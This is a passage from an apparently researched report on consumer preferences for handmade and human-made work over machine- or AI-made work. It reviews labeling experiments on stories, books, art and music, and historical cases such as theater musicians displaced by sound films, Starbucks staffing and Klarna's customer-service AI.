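The students who had read about birds bid 58 percent more for the hand-knitted coaster than for the machine-made one. This was far above the 17 percent in the press release, but the difference was only about 38 US cents. The students who had read about lack of control bid 34 percent less for the hand-knitted coaster. Reading one article probably would not have such a strong and lasting effect on an actual shopper, and the researchers measured the bids only minutes later. If the effect did carry over to shoppers, it could hurt craft sales, because feeling powerless is common.

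The effect of a handmade label may also depend on the buyer's temperament. According to QUT (2025), the Australian university where all three researchers work, Degirmenci, Mathmann and Mortimer asked people to imagine buying a mug for a loved one. One group learned that it was handmade, another that it was machine-made, and a third learned nothing about how it was made. The handmade label made participants feel that the mug contained more love and raised the price they would pay, but only among people who like to take their time over decisions. People who prefer to act quickly felt more love for the mug with no label.

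The researchers then analyzed more than 9,000 Facebook posts from the verified page of Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods. *Does ‘made with love’ sell?*, their article in The Australia Today, reports that posts about handmade products were shared less when their wording focused more on quick action. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because Etsy's marketers wrote the posts. Their wording can prompt readers to think about acting quickly, but it does not reveal readers' temperaments. Sharing a post also costs nothing, unlike buying a product.

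### Tradition, authenticity and beliefs about quality

Other experiments suggest that buyers care about the producer's motives. In *How Traditional Production Shapes Perceptions of Product Quality*, Wilcox, Laporte and Lasker (2024) studied traditional methods, which can include old machines as well as handwork. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they report six experiments with nearly 2,500 participants and products such as wine, food and clothing. People rated traditionally made products higher in quality and were more willing to buy them. Assumptions about the company's size, the product's scarcity or the effort involved did not explain the preference.

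Wilcox and colleagues argue that buyers see a company that keeps to old methods as a guardian of cultural heritage, and therefore think better of its products. This effect disappeared when participants had reason to doubt the company's motive. Traditional milling no longer improved their opinion of a bread when they learned that the baker had adopted it only because competitors sold similar products. Traditionally made chocolate lost its advantage when a multinational company made it. Large firms may therefore earn less from a handmade line than small workshops do, even if the work is the same. That would protect small producers but limit the number of jobs, since the companies best able to hire thousands of craftspeople are the ones buyers trust least.

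The bread results reflect a preference for quality, although the belief about quality rests on a moral judgment rather than on anything in the bread. The same is true of the three Chinese experiments in *How hand-made affects consumers’ perceived nutritional quality of organic food*, where people judged handmade organic food to be more nutritious than machine-made organic food, a belief that a nutrition label could correct.

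Authenticity, the sense that a thing is genuine or true to its principles, adds to a product's appeal in a similar way. For *Disambiguating authenticity*, O'Connor, Carroll and Kovács (2017) analyzed about 1.25 million online reviews of restaurants in New York, Los Angeles and Dallas. They scored the words in each review for several kinds of authenticity, including craft authenticity, which means using the proper techniques and ingredients. After they controlled for signs of quality, reviews describing a restaurant as strong in craft authenticity gave it about 0.6 to 1.2 more stars out of five than reviews describing it as inauthentic. The reviews do not establish that authenticity caused the higher ratings, because diners may write about the chef's craft when they have enjoyed the meal.

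The same researchers therefore gave 96 people four samples of identical chocolate, each with a story about a different kind of authentic producer. Participants said what they would pay for each, compared with a typical price of one dollar. Every sample came with a story, so it is difficult to say how much any story added to these prices. Participants also received their favorite chocolate free, whatever price they had named.

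### Replications

No published meta-analysis appears to have pooled experiments on the handmade effect to estimate its average size. Qin and colleagues review the research without pooling it and describe the findings as contradictory. Some researchers found that handmade labels raise perceived quality and prices, while others found that the labels remind people of small, dirty workshops.

No one seems to have repeated the original 2015 experiments exactly, but other teams have found the effect in their own experiments. Song and colleagues found it for a mug, a coaster and a scarf, in both the United States and Hong Kong, among participants who had not thought about lacking control immediately beforehand. But each of those comparisons involved only about 100 people, and small published experiments tend to overstate effects. When the research blog Data Colada repeated ten studies from two leading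 marketing journals, most of the original findings did not replicate, and the effects that were in the same direction were much smaller. The handmade effect probably exists, given how many teams have found it, but it is likely smaller than the published estimates.

### Cheap objects, imagined purchases and equal prices

Most of the products in these experiments were cheap, so the results may not apply to expensive goods. A 17 percent premium on a $10 mug is $1.70, which a shopper might pay without much thought. The same premium on a $2,000 sofa is $340. She might pay a larger percentage for a sofa she will keep for decades, or no premium at all.

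Participants usually imagined the purchase, which tends to inflate the premium. In the coaster experiment they made real bids, but a successful bidder paid her own bid, unlike in the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, so she had a reason to bid less than the coaster was worth to her. This applied to both coasters and probably affected the size of the bids more than the direction of the difference. Conlon and Schwardmann used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method in their market for computer games, and their buyers showed no preference for human-designed games after learning who had designed them.

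The experiments do not always compare a person's work with a machine's. In most of Song and colleagues' experiments, participants were not told how the regular product was made and could have assumed that people helped make it. In the tattoo experiment, a tattooist or doctor supervised the robot, so either option would have given someone work.

Equal prices are the largest obstacle to drawing conclusions about jobs from these experiments. Granulo and colleagues told participants that the eyeglass frames would cost the same whether humans or robots made them. When prices are equal, even a slight preference for human work can decide the purchase, but a craftsman usually has to charge more than a factory. In the earlier example, a handmade mug cost $25 and a machine-made one $10. If buyers valued the machine-made mug at $12, a 17 percent premium would add about $2 and the 58 percent premium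 from the coaster experiment about $7, both well below the $15 price difference. Only buyers with premiums far above the average would choose the handmade mug, and an average bid is not enough to estimate how many of them there are.

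## Experiments that change only the AI label

Researchers study attitudes to AI much as they study attitudes to handwork. They show two randomly chosen groups the same story, picture or song, and tell one group that a person made it and the other that an AI did. For example, people might rate a poem 5.3 out of seven on average when told that a poet wrote it, and 5.0 when told that ChatGPT did. The 0.3-point drop is an AI disclosure penalty, the fall in ratings or demand when buyers learn that AI made a work.

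Participants in the handmade experiments mostly judged products from a picture or a description. Participants in experiments with poems or songs can read or hear the work itself, so they do not have to guess how good it is. The main weakness of changing only the label is that it leaves out real differences between human and AI work. If an AI's songs are better, listeners may still choose them after learning that an AI made them. Some researchers therefore collect both human and AI works and show them with and without labels.

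### One story, two supposed authors

Most label experiments collect only ratings, but Abel and Johnson also asked participants for money and work. In December 2024, they recruited 654 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Everyone read a short biography of the fiction writer Jason Brown and then the first half of a story that OpenAI's GPT-4 had written in imitation of him. The story is about a professor struggling to finish his novel, who gets an email from a student who used AI to come up with ideas for an assignment. Half of the participants learned that AI had written the story, and the other half had no reason to doubt that Brown was the author.

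At the midpoint, participants used the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method to bid for the ending, once with part of their 50-cent bonus and once with minutes of typing work.

Readers who knew about the AI scored the story 0.28 standard deviations lower across seven questions combined, so a typical reader in this group rated it lower than about 61 percent of the readers who credited Brown did. The gap was widest for authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. Yet both groups offered about 18 cents on average, differing by only 0.2 cents. The time they were willing to spend typing differed by about two seconds, and the AI group read the first half only about 2 percent faster.

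Abel and Johnson then asked whether participants would have offered a different amount if the other author had written the story. About 62 percent said no, 37 percent said they would pay more for human writing, and 1.5 percent said they would pay more for AI writing. *Would you read a story written by a machine?* (2025), their summary for a general audience, describes the 37 percent as almost 40 percent who would have paid less for the same story from an AI. Explaining their preference, 81 percent of this group said human writing is more meaningful and 64 percent said they care about writers' livelihoods. Concern for livelihoods is an origin preference, but it had no visible effect on what these people offered.

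Ratings may still be related to price. Participants who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more for the ending. At that rate, a 0.28 standard deviation drop in ratings would lower offers by only about 1.3 cents, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. Abel and Johnson can rule out a fall in offers of more than 0.18 standard deviations with 95 percent confidence, so a large price penalty is unlikely for this purchase, but a small one is possible.

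The timing of the offers may also matter. Someone halfway through a story wants to know how it ends, whoever wrote it, and Abel and Johnson acknowledge that readers might behave differently when deciding whether to start one. Evidence of the AI group's engagement was mixed. Its members were 6.6 percentage points less likely to remember who had spoken a particular line, but they typed 19 percent more words during the typing task, where a disappointed reader might have made less effort.

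### The penalty in ratings

In March 2023, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023) reported that disclosing the use of AI had no meaningful effect on how people rated writing. The same researchers later reached the opposite conclusion with much more data. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, their article in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, covers 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants, run between March 2023 and June 2024.

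Each participant read one short poem or story. ChatGPT wrote the texts in all but one of the experiments. The label named either an AI or a person as the author. It described the person as "a poet" in the earliest experiment and as an anonymous participant in a previous study in the rest. Readers then rated the writing's quality and creativity and how much they enjoyed it. In later experiments, they rated its overall appeal instead.

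Naming an AI as the author lowered the ratings by 6.2 percent on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, an article from Berg's business school. The trade-magazine article *The authenticity penalty* reports a small average effect of 0.24 standard deviations and a statistically significant drop in 14 of the 16 experiments. Abel and Johnson found an effect of similar size, although their human author was an acclaimed writer rather than an anonymous amateur.

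The effect is small, which may be why the 2023 paper did not find it. In the earliest of the 16 experiments, 1,342 people read poems by ChatGPT, and the penalty appeared under one statistical method but not another. It was clearer in a later experiment with prose from the newer GPT-4. The researchers suggest in their *Online Appendix* that the form of the writing, the better model or the fading novelty of ChatGPT could explain the change.

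The researchers also tried to reduce the penalty for the AI label, but nothing worked reliably. The penalty was smaller for stories about aliens than for stories about people in one experiment, but not when they repeated it with new stories. Asking readers to judge objective quality instead of artistry made no difference, and neither did having them first read an article about the emotional abilities of AI. Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture made the penalty larger in one experiment, but two repeats did not confirm this.

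The label might only have drawn attention to real faults in the AI's writing. To test this, the researchers gave 1,572 people prize-winning stories from a Writer's Digest competition, all presumably written without AI. Readers still rated the stories lower if they thought an AI had written them. The drop was almost the same (0.390 points compared with 0.393) if they thought a person had written them with an AI model. A writer who admits to using AI may therefore lose as much goodwill as if AI had written everything. If buyers in other markets respond in the same way, a human-made premium would go only to people who do without AI or hide their use of it.

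Raj and colleagues think readers penalize AI writing because it seems less authentic. Across the eight experiments that measured perceived authenticity, it accounted for about nine-tenths of the drop in ratings. But a general dislike of the AI label could have lowered both the authenticity scores and the ratings. The evidence that handmade products seem to contain love has the same weakness.

Only one of the 16 experiments involved a real payment. Its 864 participants could give up a 10-cent bonus to read another sample by the same kind of author, and the label had no detectable effect on their choices. When the AI had no name or picture, the label also had no detectable effect on ratings. When the AI was humanized, ratings fell but willingness to give up the bonus did not.

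### Bids for pictures and poems

Art auctions give people more to lose than ten cents. The 2026 auctions that Heinrich and colleagues registered build on a laboratory study that Tom Lane, Harry Pickard and Matthew Walker began in 2024. They planned 12 sessions of 20 people, or about 60 people in each of four groups. Before the auctions, they used an online survey to find images whose origin people could not identify. Such images were easy to find. Participants estimated the chance that each image was human-made, and their answers were off by an average of 44 percentage points, compared with 50 if they had always answered "50 percent."

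In their 2025 working paper *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production*, Lane, Pickard and Walker reported that buyers did not favor human work. But bids varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.33. If that figure is in pounds, a comparison of two groups of 60 would reliably detect only a difference of about £1.20 or more. The laboratory study could have missed a penalty as large as the one Raj and colleagues found in ratings.

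The 2026 study is larger, with at least 252 people in each group, enough to detect a difference of about 58 pence. The human pictures come from art students, the archives of Newcastle University and the Kunsthalle Bremen, a German art museum. The AI pictures come from the image generator Midjourney. For the mugs, the team used human haiku from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright books, and AI haiku from Anthropic's Claude. They planned to keep only works that people could not identify as human or AI, and to pair each human picture with an AI picture that people would pay a similar amount for without knowing the source. This leaves origin as the main difference between the groups, but it also removes any work that people can recognize as human, which may be the kind buyers would pay most for.

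The team predicted that people would bid less for AI work in both categories. Data collection was due to end on July 17, 2026. Six days later, the Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH) announced *A Silver Lining?* (2026), a working paper on preferences in two domains. The change in title from *No silver lining* could mean that the larger study found some preference for human work, but the announcement does not report any bids.

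### Books and songs

People usually buy a book before reading it, so expectations matter more than they did in Abel and Johnson's experiment. Manewitsch and Kalb (2025), in *Explaining Consumer Preferences for AI- and Human-Authored Books*, studied this situation with a mock online bookstore. Each of 1,101 American adults picked a favorite genre and saw a page for one book, with a cover, a short description and the author. An AI tool produced the covers and descriptions. The groups differed only in whether the page named a person or an AI as the author.

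Participants said they would pay an average of $19.76 for the human's book and $14.13 for the AI's, a premium of 40 percent. They would pay roughly what they expected the human's book to cost ($19.51), but $2.43 less than they expected the AI's book to cost ($16.56). The effect was about the same for fiction and nonfiction, including business books and cookbooks. The effect was weaker, but still present, among people who were enthusiastic about AI or used it often.

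Part of this premium reflects expected quality. Participants had not read the book, but they expected the human's book to be better, at 5.19 out of seven compared with 4.03 for the AI's. The gap in perceived effort was larger, at 5.29 compared with 3.30. Manewitsch and Kalb excluded 232 people who incorrectly answered a check question about the author, about one in six of those who remained after the other checks. Real shoppers who overlook the author would not pay a premium, so the average premium across all shoppers would probably be lower than 40 percent.

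In music experiments, the effect of an AI label varied by genre. For *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026), Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement played electronic dance music to listeners in 2024 and varied whether a label identified it as AI-generated. The label did not lower ratings of songs or playlists, with or without vocals. A similar second experiment added pop music and included songs by both people and AI. Listeners preferred the AI songs, but disclosure reduced their wish to hear a song again and the amount they would pay to listen to it. Most of the reduction came from pop listeners.

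One possible reason is that pop fans often follow a particular singer, while people may play dance music mainly to dance. That would fit Granulo and colleagues' finding that human work matters more for goods that express identity. Friedrichsen and colleagues do not test this explanation. They also do not report how much willingness to pay fell, or whether it ended up lower for the labeled AI songs than for the human ones. That comparison matters more to musicians than the penalty itself, because if listeners still prefer the labeled AI songs, disclosure would slow musicians' loss of income without reversing it.

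### Favoring people or disliking machines

People might rate work labeled as AI-made below work labeled as human-made because they dislike AI, or because they give extra credit to human authors. To separate the two, researchers need a third group that sees no label. Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline included one in their 2023 paper, *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 and professional writers from Accenture write advertising copy for five products and persuasive messages for five uncontroversial campaigns, such as one for eating less junk food. Some texts were written by a person alone, some by the AI alone, and some by one finishing what the other had started.

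In *Study gauges how people perceive AI-created content*, written for the MIT Sloan School of Management, Walsh describes a study by Zhang and Gosline. Participants who did not know how the texts were written preferred the AI's. Knowing raised participants' ratings of texts that a person had worked on but did not change their ratings of the AI's own texts. Zhang and Gosline concluded that people favor human work but do not mind AI work.

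This conflicts with the experiments by Raj and colleagues, in which readers gave no credit for human involvement once AI had played any part. The type of writing may explain the conflict. Readers may think a person can usefully check advertising copy, but see a poem or story as an expression of the author's feelings that AI assistance spoils. The people who worked on the writing also differed. Zhang and Gosline used professionals, while Raj and colleagues described theirs as participants in an earlier study.

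The effect of an AI label also depends on whether people can compare it with a human label. In a set of art experiments published in 2023, with 2,965 participants across them, researchers showed the same images with randomly assigned labels. In one experiment, 119 people each saw 14 images labeled as human-made and 14 labeled as AI-made. They rated the AI-labeled images lower on everything from color to skill, even though more than 70 percent said they could not have told the two kinds apart without the labels. In another, 415 people each saw only one kind of label or none. They still rated AI-labeled images as less expensive and less skillful than unlabeled ones, but their ratings of qualities such as color and complexity did not differ.

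People thought a painting labeled as human-made was more creative if they had just seen one labeled as AI-made than if they had just seen another labeled as human-made. The researchers found this effect again with 789 people, and then with a representative sample of 709 people in the US. A separate experiment with 952 participants found a bias against AI art only when people saw human and AI pieces together. These experiments measured ratings and estimates of value, not purchases, but they suggest that the spread of AI pictures could make human pictures more attractive, at least to people who see both with accurate labels.

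The effect of comparison has limits when the AI's work is more useful. For *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (2025), 846 people chose between two answers to questions such as "What started WWII?" One answer came from a person on the question-and-answer sites Quora or Stack Overflow, and the other came from an AI model. People preferred the AI's answers overall, and most still chose them when told the source. In the main analysis, disclosure raised the odds of choosing the human answer by about 12 percent. If 40 out of 100 people would have picked it without a label, about 43 would with one.

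The participants were paid volunteers who answered a survey on a website or in the messaging app Telegram, though the researchers call the study a field experiment. They did not have to pay for an answer or act on it. The AI answers were also 22 to 50 percent longer than the human ones on average, which may have made them look more thorough. The researchers report that the label mattered more to people with programming skills and had an effect only among men. These differences are uncertain because the researchers calculated the margin of error by treating everyone of the same gender as a single cluster, which leaves too few clusters for a reliable estimate.

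### Evidence of effort

Manewitsch and Kalb's participants thought an AI author had made much less effort, and Raj and colleagues also found that perceived effort accounted for much of the penalty in several experiments. If buyers value effort, creators might earn more by showing how they work. In *Struggle Premium*, Sultana, Islam and colleagues asked 70 people, most of them students, about signs of effort. Participants most often chose videos of the creative process, followed by the time spent and written explanations. They chose mistakes and corrections less often, although people sometimes see small flaws as proof that an object is handmade.

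About 73 percent of the 70 respondents said they would pay more for human-made work, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The question allowed only two answers and mentioned no price, so the result gives little information about the size of a premium. Participants had also just seen examples with signs of effort attached, and no control group saw the same examples without them. Another question asked them to compare human work that showed effort with AI work that did not, so their answers cannot show whether they preferred the effort or the human maker.

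Sultana and colleagues report that signs of effort improved opinions of AI-generated work too. If that holds up in a proper experiment, human creators could not rely on process videos to set themselves apart, because an AI company could publish its system's many drafts and people might count those as effort.

### Letters from a charity

Disclosure did affect donations in a fundraising experiment. In *AI helps until you say it does*, Niu, Wang and colleagues gave potential donors letters written by a person or an AI, some of them edited by the other. All the versions raised donations by similar amounts when the letters did not mention AI. The gain disappeared when donors learned that AI had been involved, even if it had only edited a person's letter.

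Readers paid the same for an AI's story, but a donor is not buying the letter. She reads it partly to judge whether the charity is sincere and will use her money well, and she may take the use of AI as a sign that the charity cares less. Zhang and Gosline mention a similar experiment from 2022, in which people thought less of the sender of a consoling email if AI had helped to write it. In both cases, people use the text to judge the sender. By the same reasoning, clients may object to AI in a personal letter from their lawyer but not in the contract that comes with it.

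### Why the results differ

The experiments that measured payment or willingness to pay, and the ratings that go with them, line up as follows.

| Experiment | What people judged | Response | Real money | Effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues, average of 16 experiments | Poems and stories | Ratings after reading | No | 6.2% lower |
| Raj and colleagues, one of the 16 | Stories | Giving up 10 cents to read another | Yes | None detected |
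| Abel and Johnson | Half a story | Ratings | No | 0.28 standard deviations lower |
| Abel and Johnson | Half a story | Offers of up to 50 cents for the ending | Yes | None detected |
| Lane, Pickard and Walker | Pictures | Auction bids | Yes | None detected |
| Manewitsch and Kalb | Description of a book | Stated price before reading | No | 28% lower |
| Friedrichsen and colleagues | Pop and dance songs | Willingness to pay to listen | Not stated | Lower, mainly for pop |
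| Niu and colleagues | Fundraising letters | Donations | Yes | Gain from the letter disappeared |

Readers consistently give lower ratings to creative writing that they think an AI wrote, but the AI label has made no detectable difference to what they pay with real money. The contrast is widest with the books, where the label lowered the price people said they would pay by more than a quarter. People tend to overstate what they would pay when no money is at stake, but that can explain only part of the gap. Even if Manewitsch and Kalb's participants had overstated what they would pay for the human's book by 21 percent, the average in Schmidt and Bijmolt's analysis, and for the AI's book not at all, a premium of $2.20, or 16 percent, would remain.

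The rest may come from whether people could try the product. Abel and Johnson's participants had read half of the story, and Lane, Pickard and Walker's bidders could see the pictures. Conlon and Schwardmann's buyers had also tried the games first, and they showed no preference for human-designed ones either. Once people can judge a product themselves, they have less reason to expect poor quality because of the label. This would make the premium largest for things people buy without trying, such as novels by unknown authors, and smaller for anything with a free sample.

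The real-money experiments were also too small, or had too little money at stake, to rule out a modest premium. But a modest premium would rarely cover the difference in cost between a human writer and an AI.

These experiments may still understate what some buyers would pay, for two reasons. First, each participant in the auctions and in both story experiments saw only one label, so they could not compare human and AI work as shoppers often can in online stores. That comparison made human art look better in ratings. Second, the products were not exclusive, and exclusivity added value to human work in Imas and Mandel's experiment. But stores also let customers compare prices, and none of the experiments in the table asked people to choose between a human's work and a cheaper one by an AI.

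## Services where people and machines already compete

For decades, customers of some services have been able to choose between a person and a cheaper machine. Employment counts, company accounts and fares show the results. Music has the longest history of this competition.

### The player piano and the bar pianist

Edwin Votey invented the player piano in 1895. Air passing through a pattern of holes in a paper roll pushed down the keys to play the music, and the owner only had to pump the pedals. Hotels and bars could have replaced their pianists with player pianos long ago, but some still hire pianists, and player pianos have almost disappeared.

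In *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, Adam Ozimek, chief economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organization, uses this history to argue that many jobs will survive AI because customers value the person as well as the result. He calls this "the human touch." Recordings have competed with live musicians for even longer, and anyone can now hear the best concerts of the past for almost nothing, yet bars still pay bands to play, even bad ones. According to Ozimek, more than 200,000 Americans work as musicians or composers, more than at any time since 1850.

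The player piano also did less harm than musicians expected. In 1906, the composer John Philip Sousa warned that such machines would make children stop practicing. But concert pianists and music teachers kept their jobs, and some musicians found new work recording performances for piano rolls, according to Scientific American's *AI music is booming, and the player piano saw it coming*.

Part of the reason may be that a concert audience wants somebody to respond to. *After the Music Box* (Michaud, 2019) quotes a review of a 1926 concert in Donaueschingen, Germany, where a piano played by itself, faster and more precisely than any person could. When the music stopped, there was "an uneasy pause" because the audience did not know whether to applaud a machine. Audiences can get used to machines, though. Michaud also describes 2,000 people singing and dancing at a hologram's concert in New York.

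Hardly anyone wants a player piano now, so it is a weak test of demand for pianists. Many hotels that want cheap background music play recordings instead.

### What recorded sound did to theater musicians

Ozimek acknowledges that the pianists, organists and orchestras that theaters hired to accompany silent films lost that work completely. Films with recorded sound arrived in the late 1920s. In August 1927, US theaters had only 140 machines for playing them. By January 1931, 13,128 of the country's 21,993 theaters could show sound films, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931).

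The bureau counted theater musicians from the records of their union, whose employed members had to pay it 2 percent of their income.

| Fiscal year | Theater musicians who paid |
|---|---|
| 1928–29 | 19,780 |
| 1929–30 | 13,860 |
| 1930–31 | 9,795 |

Half of these jobs disappeared within two years. The Depression began during that time, so sound films may not explain the whole drop. But *The Birth of the Talkies* reports that a studio manager estimated in July 1929 that theaters were doing 30 percent more business than in 1928, so the first losses came while the industry was growing. *Dream machine* (2026) puts the losses at roughly 22,000 jobs, about twice the bureau's count.

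The losses depended on what the musicians did. In the grandest theaters, an orchestra of 50 to 75 gave its own concert before the film and accompanied the stage acts. In others, 7 to 40 musicians played for variety shows presented along with a film. The bureau found that sound films had not reduced the number of musicians in either kind of theater. In ordinary movie theaters, one to seven musicians had played only to accompany the film, and owners dismissed them once the film supplied its own music.

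This comparison is more informative than the survival of bar pianists because the bureau looked at every kind of theater that had employed musicians. But it gave no separate totals for each kind, so its statement that the grand theaters kept their orchestras is hard to check. In New York City, the number of theater musicians fell from 3,200 to 1,500. The city's musicians' union, Local 802 AFM, later complained that theaters had eliminated orchestras and actors "in order to swell profits." Some owners may therefore have dropped the live show as well, once a sound film could fill the seats without it.

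The musicians tried to persuade audiences to want human performances. Their national union raised money for advertisements in 800 newspapers praising music by "visible musicians," according to Harvard Business Reports (1930). Local 802 picketed theaters and printed 50,000 buttons calling for the return of "living music." The campaigns did not bring the jobs back, but filmgoers may still have valued live music. Sound films also let them hear the actors speak, and they could seldom choose between the same film with and without an orchestra.

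Sound films also created work for projectionists. Theaters that had needed one projectionist and a boy helper now needed two licensed projectionists. Theater chains claimed the projectionists they added outnumbered the roughly 10,000 musicians who lost their jobs. Few musicians could take these jobs, because no agreement let them move from the orchestra pit to the projection booth. One pianist had earned about $40 a week in a small theater until October 1930. When the bureau interviewed him, he was hoping for a job as a translator, and his family sometimes did not know where the next day's food would come from.

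Television hurt other entertainers in a similar way. Koenig (2023), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, compared places that got a television station at different times in the mid-twentieth century. A new station raised pay most for the top entertainers and hurt those below star level. In an earlier draft, Koenig reported that the top 1 percent's share of income rose by 50 percent and that employment fell sharply among less successful entertainers.

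Some live music survived because record companies funded it, not because listeners were willing to pay. From August 1942, members of the national musicians' union refused to make recordings for up to 27 months, until record companies agreed to pay a royalty into a fund for unemployed musicians. After a second strike in 1948, the companies began paying into a trust that still funds free live concerts.

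### How many musicians are left

Ozimek's total of 200,000 depends on who is counted. The Census Bureau (2023) reported 128,001 musicians and singers and 45,636 music directors and composers in 2021, or about 174,000 together. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *NYC metro area tops in employment of musicians, singers, and related workers* (2016) reported only about 60,000 jobs in May 2015. That figure comes from a survey of employers, so it leaves out the many self-employed musicians.

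Even the largest figure looks less impressive beside US population growth. A reader commented under Ozimek's essay that the population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900, and the number of musicians only about two and a half times. If those figures are right, the country has a little over half as many musicians per person as it did then. Americans became much richer after 1970, but the economist Alan Krueger's book *Rockonomics* put musicians at 0.13 percent of the workforce, the same as in 1970, according to getAbstract.

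Most musicians earn little. Krueger found that a typical artist made roughly $20,000 in 2016. Live shows bring in far more than they used to, but the share of ticket revenue going to the top 1 percent of artists rose from 26 percent in 1982 to 60 percent in 2017, according to a review of Krueger's book (Institute of Economic Affairs, 2020). The premium for live music has lasted more than a century, and it supports a small occupation with a few very rich members.

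### Chess

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a phone can now beat any human player. Yet fans still follow human tournaments. In the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Human Touch* (2026), a podcast with Ozimek, the host Cardiff Garcia points out that fans are outraged when they suspect a player of secretly using a computer, even though the computer's help would improve the moves.

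Chess is about as clear an example of a preference for human performance as any market offers. Stronger games played by machines are available free, but spectators choose weaker ones because people are playing them. They want to see whether a person can find the move, so a machine that finds it faster is not a substitute.

Chess creates very few jobs, however. The two players in the 2024 world championship match shared a prize fund of $2.5 million, and any number of people could watch the same game online. More fans would make the best players richer without requiring many more players. A bar band can play to only one room at a time, so local live music can employ many more people than chess, even if each listener pays little.

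### Jobs that disappeared

Pianists and chess players come to mind easily because their occupations survived competition from machines. Examples chosen this way give little evidence of how often occupations survive. A fair test would list every job that a machine could do when it was introduced and count how many remained.

Telephone operators once connected calls by hand, until dial telephones let callers do it themselves. By the end of 1930, about a third of US telephones had dials, and the change cut operators' work by about two-thirds, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932). Some callers may have enjoyed talking with the operator, but they were calling to reach someone else.

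At a concert or a chess match, the person's presence is the service, or a large part of it. Theater musicians and telephone operators seem to have been a means to something else the customer wanted, such as a film with music or a connected call. A machine that does the job as well at a lower price can replace a person who is only a means. The same occupation can include both kinds of work, since a pianist might have played a recital one night and accompanied a film the next.

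Many service jobs combine work by people and machines. Ozimek's main example is waiters. Ziosk put tablets on restaurant tables in 2013, and diners in thousands of restaurants can now order and pay without speaking to anyone. Yet about 1.9 million Americans still work as waiters, slightly below the peak, and the government expects the number to fall by only 1 percent over a decade. The Olive Garden chain uses tablets but still sends a waiter to the table. Expensive restaurants are less likely to use tablets.

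Ozimek describes the waiter's job as fully automated on paper, but the tablets automated only ordering and paying. A tablet cannot carry a plate of pasta or clear a table, so the number of waiters cannot show how many diners would pay extra for one. His figure of 3.2 million cashiers has a similar problem. Self-checkout moves the scanning from the cashier to the shopper, so a shopper may join the cashier's line to avoid doing the work. Stronger evidence would come from a restaurant that could serve the whole meal without staff and charged less for it.

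### Starbucks

Starbucks is a common example of a company that tried automation and changed its mind. Imas opens his essay on work after automation with it because the company decided to hire more baristas even though machines can easily make coffee.

Starbucks' own account supports part of this. In its *Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), chief executive Brian Niccol said the company had been removing labor from its stores for a couple of years in the hope that equipment would make up for it, and that this "wasn't an accurate assumption." Starbucks paused installing new cold-drink and food equipment and dropped a plan for another cold-brew machine. It tried higher staffing in 700 stores, reported faster service and more transactions, and extended the approach to thousands more. It also brought back ceramic mugs and had baristas write notes on cups.

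Niccol's main reason for hiring was speed. He said that spending on labor did more than spending on equipment to get drinks out quickly and bring in customers. Another executive said that extra staff at busy times had longer to read order labels and made fewer mistakes as a result (Fortune, 2026). These are reasons to expect better service with more staff, but not evidence that customers would pay extra for a barista if a machine were just as fast and accurate.

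Imas's statement that Starbucks is rolling back automation is true of some machines but not of the company as a whole. During the same period, Starbucks kept installing new brewing machines, which had reached 70 percent of its US company-operated stores, and introduced an algorithm that decides the order in which baristas make drinks. In test stores, average café waits fell by two minutes. The company later credited its improvement to both larger rosters and the algorithm, and gave baristas an AI assistant that answers their questions.

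In early 2025 the company's operating margin was 8.2 percent, 4.5 percentage points lower than a year before, partly because of the extra labor. Sales then recovered, and in the quarter that ended in September 2026, sales at established stores were 7.2 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Starbucks Q4 revenue falls 4.5 pct, net income surges 408.8 pct* (2026). Most of the increase came from spending per visit, which rose 5.2 percent, while transactions rose 1.8 percent.

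Niccol has credited "a little touch of luxury" that appeals to customers at every income level, which fits Imas's reading. But Starbucks also cut slow-selling items from the menu, advertised more and offered fewer discounts. Durbin (2026), in *Starbucks says US sales remain a bright spot*, also mentions popular fall drinks and matcha, which has become a $1 billion business for the company. Starbucks closed 627 stores in September 2025 and another 250 a year later, and some of their customers probably went to the remaining stores. To isolate the value of the baristas, the company would have to run similar stores with the same menu, speed and prices, and have machines serve customers in half of them.

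### Customer service

A person who contacts a company about a missing refund mostly wants the refund, so a customer service agent is more like a telephone operator than a pianist. Companies have been quick to replace agents with AI.

Some companies have reversed course on replacing staff with AI. In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 agents, and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive said that it had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. The company began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person. Later that year, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 jobs after introducing an AI voice system, then withdrew the cuts when it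 found that it still needed the staff.

In both cases, the AI did the job worse than the company had expected. Better systems could therefore remove the reason for rehiring, and AI has improved a great deal since 2025.

In a December 2023 survey of 5,728 customers by the research company Gartner, 64 percent said they would rather companies did not use AI in customer service. Their most common worry was that it would become harder to reach a person. Many people have been stuck with an automated system that could not help them, so the preference may be mostly about quality. The question also did not mention price.

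An experiment with real customers comes closer to testing whether people prefer a human when a machine does equally well. In 2019, the marketing researcher Xueming Luo and three colleagues reported on sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company, some of whom spoke to a human agent and others to a chatbot. When the chatbot did not identify itself, it sold as much as skilled agents and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it said at the start that it was a chatbot, its sales fell by about 80 percent. Customers thought the identified chatbot knew less and cared less, although it followed the same approach.

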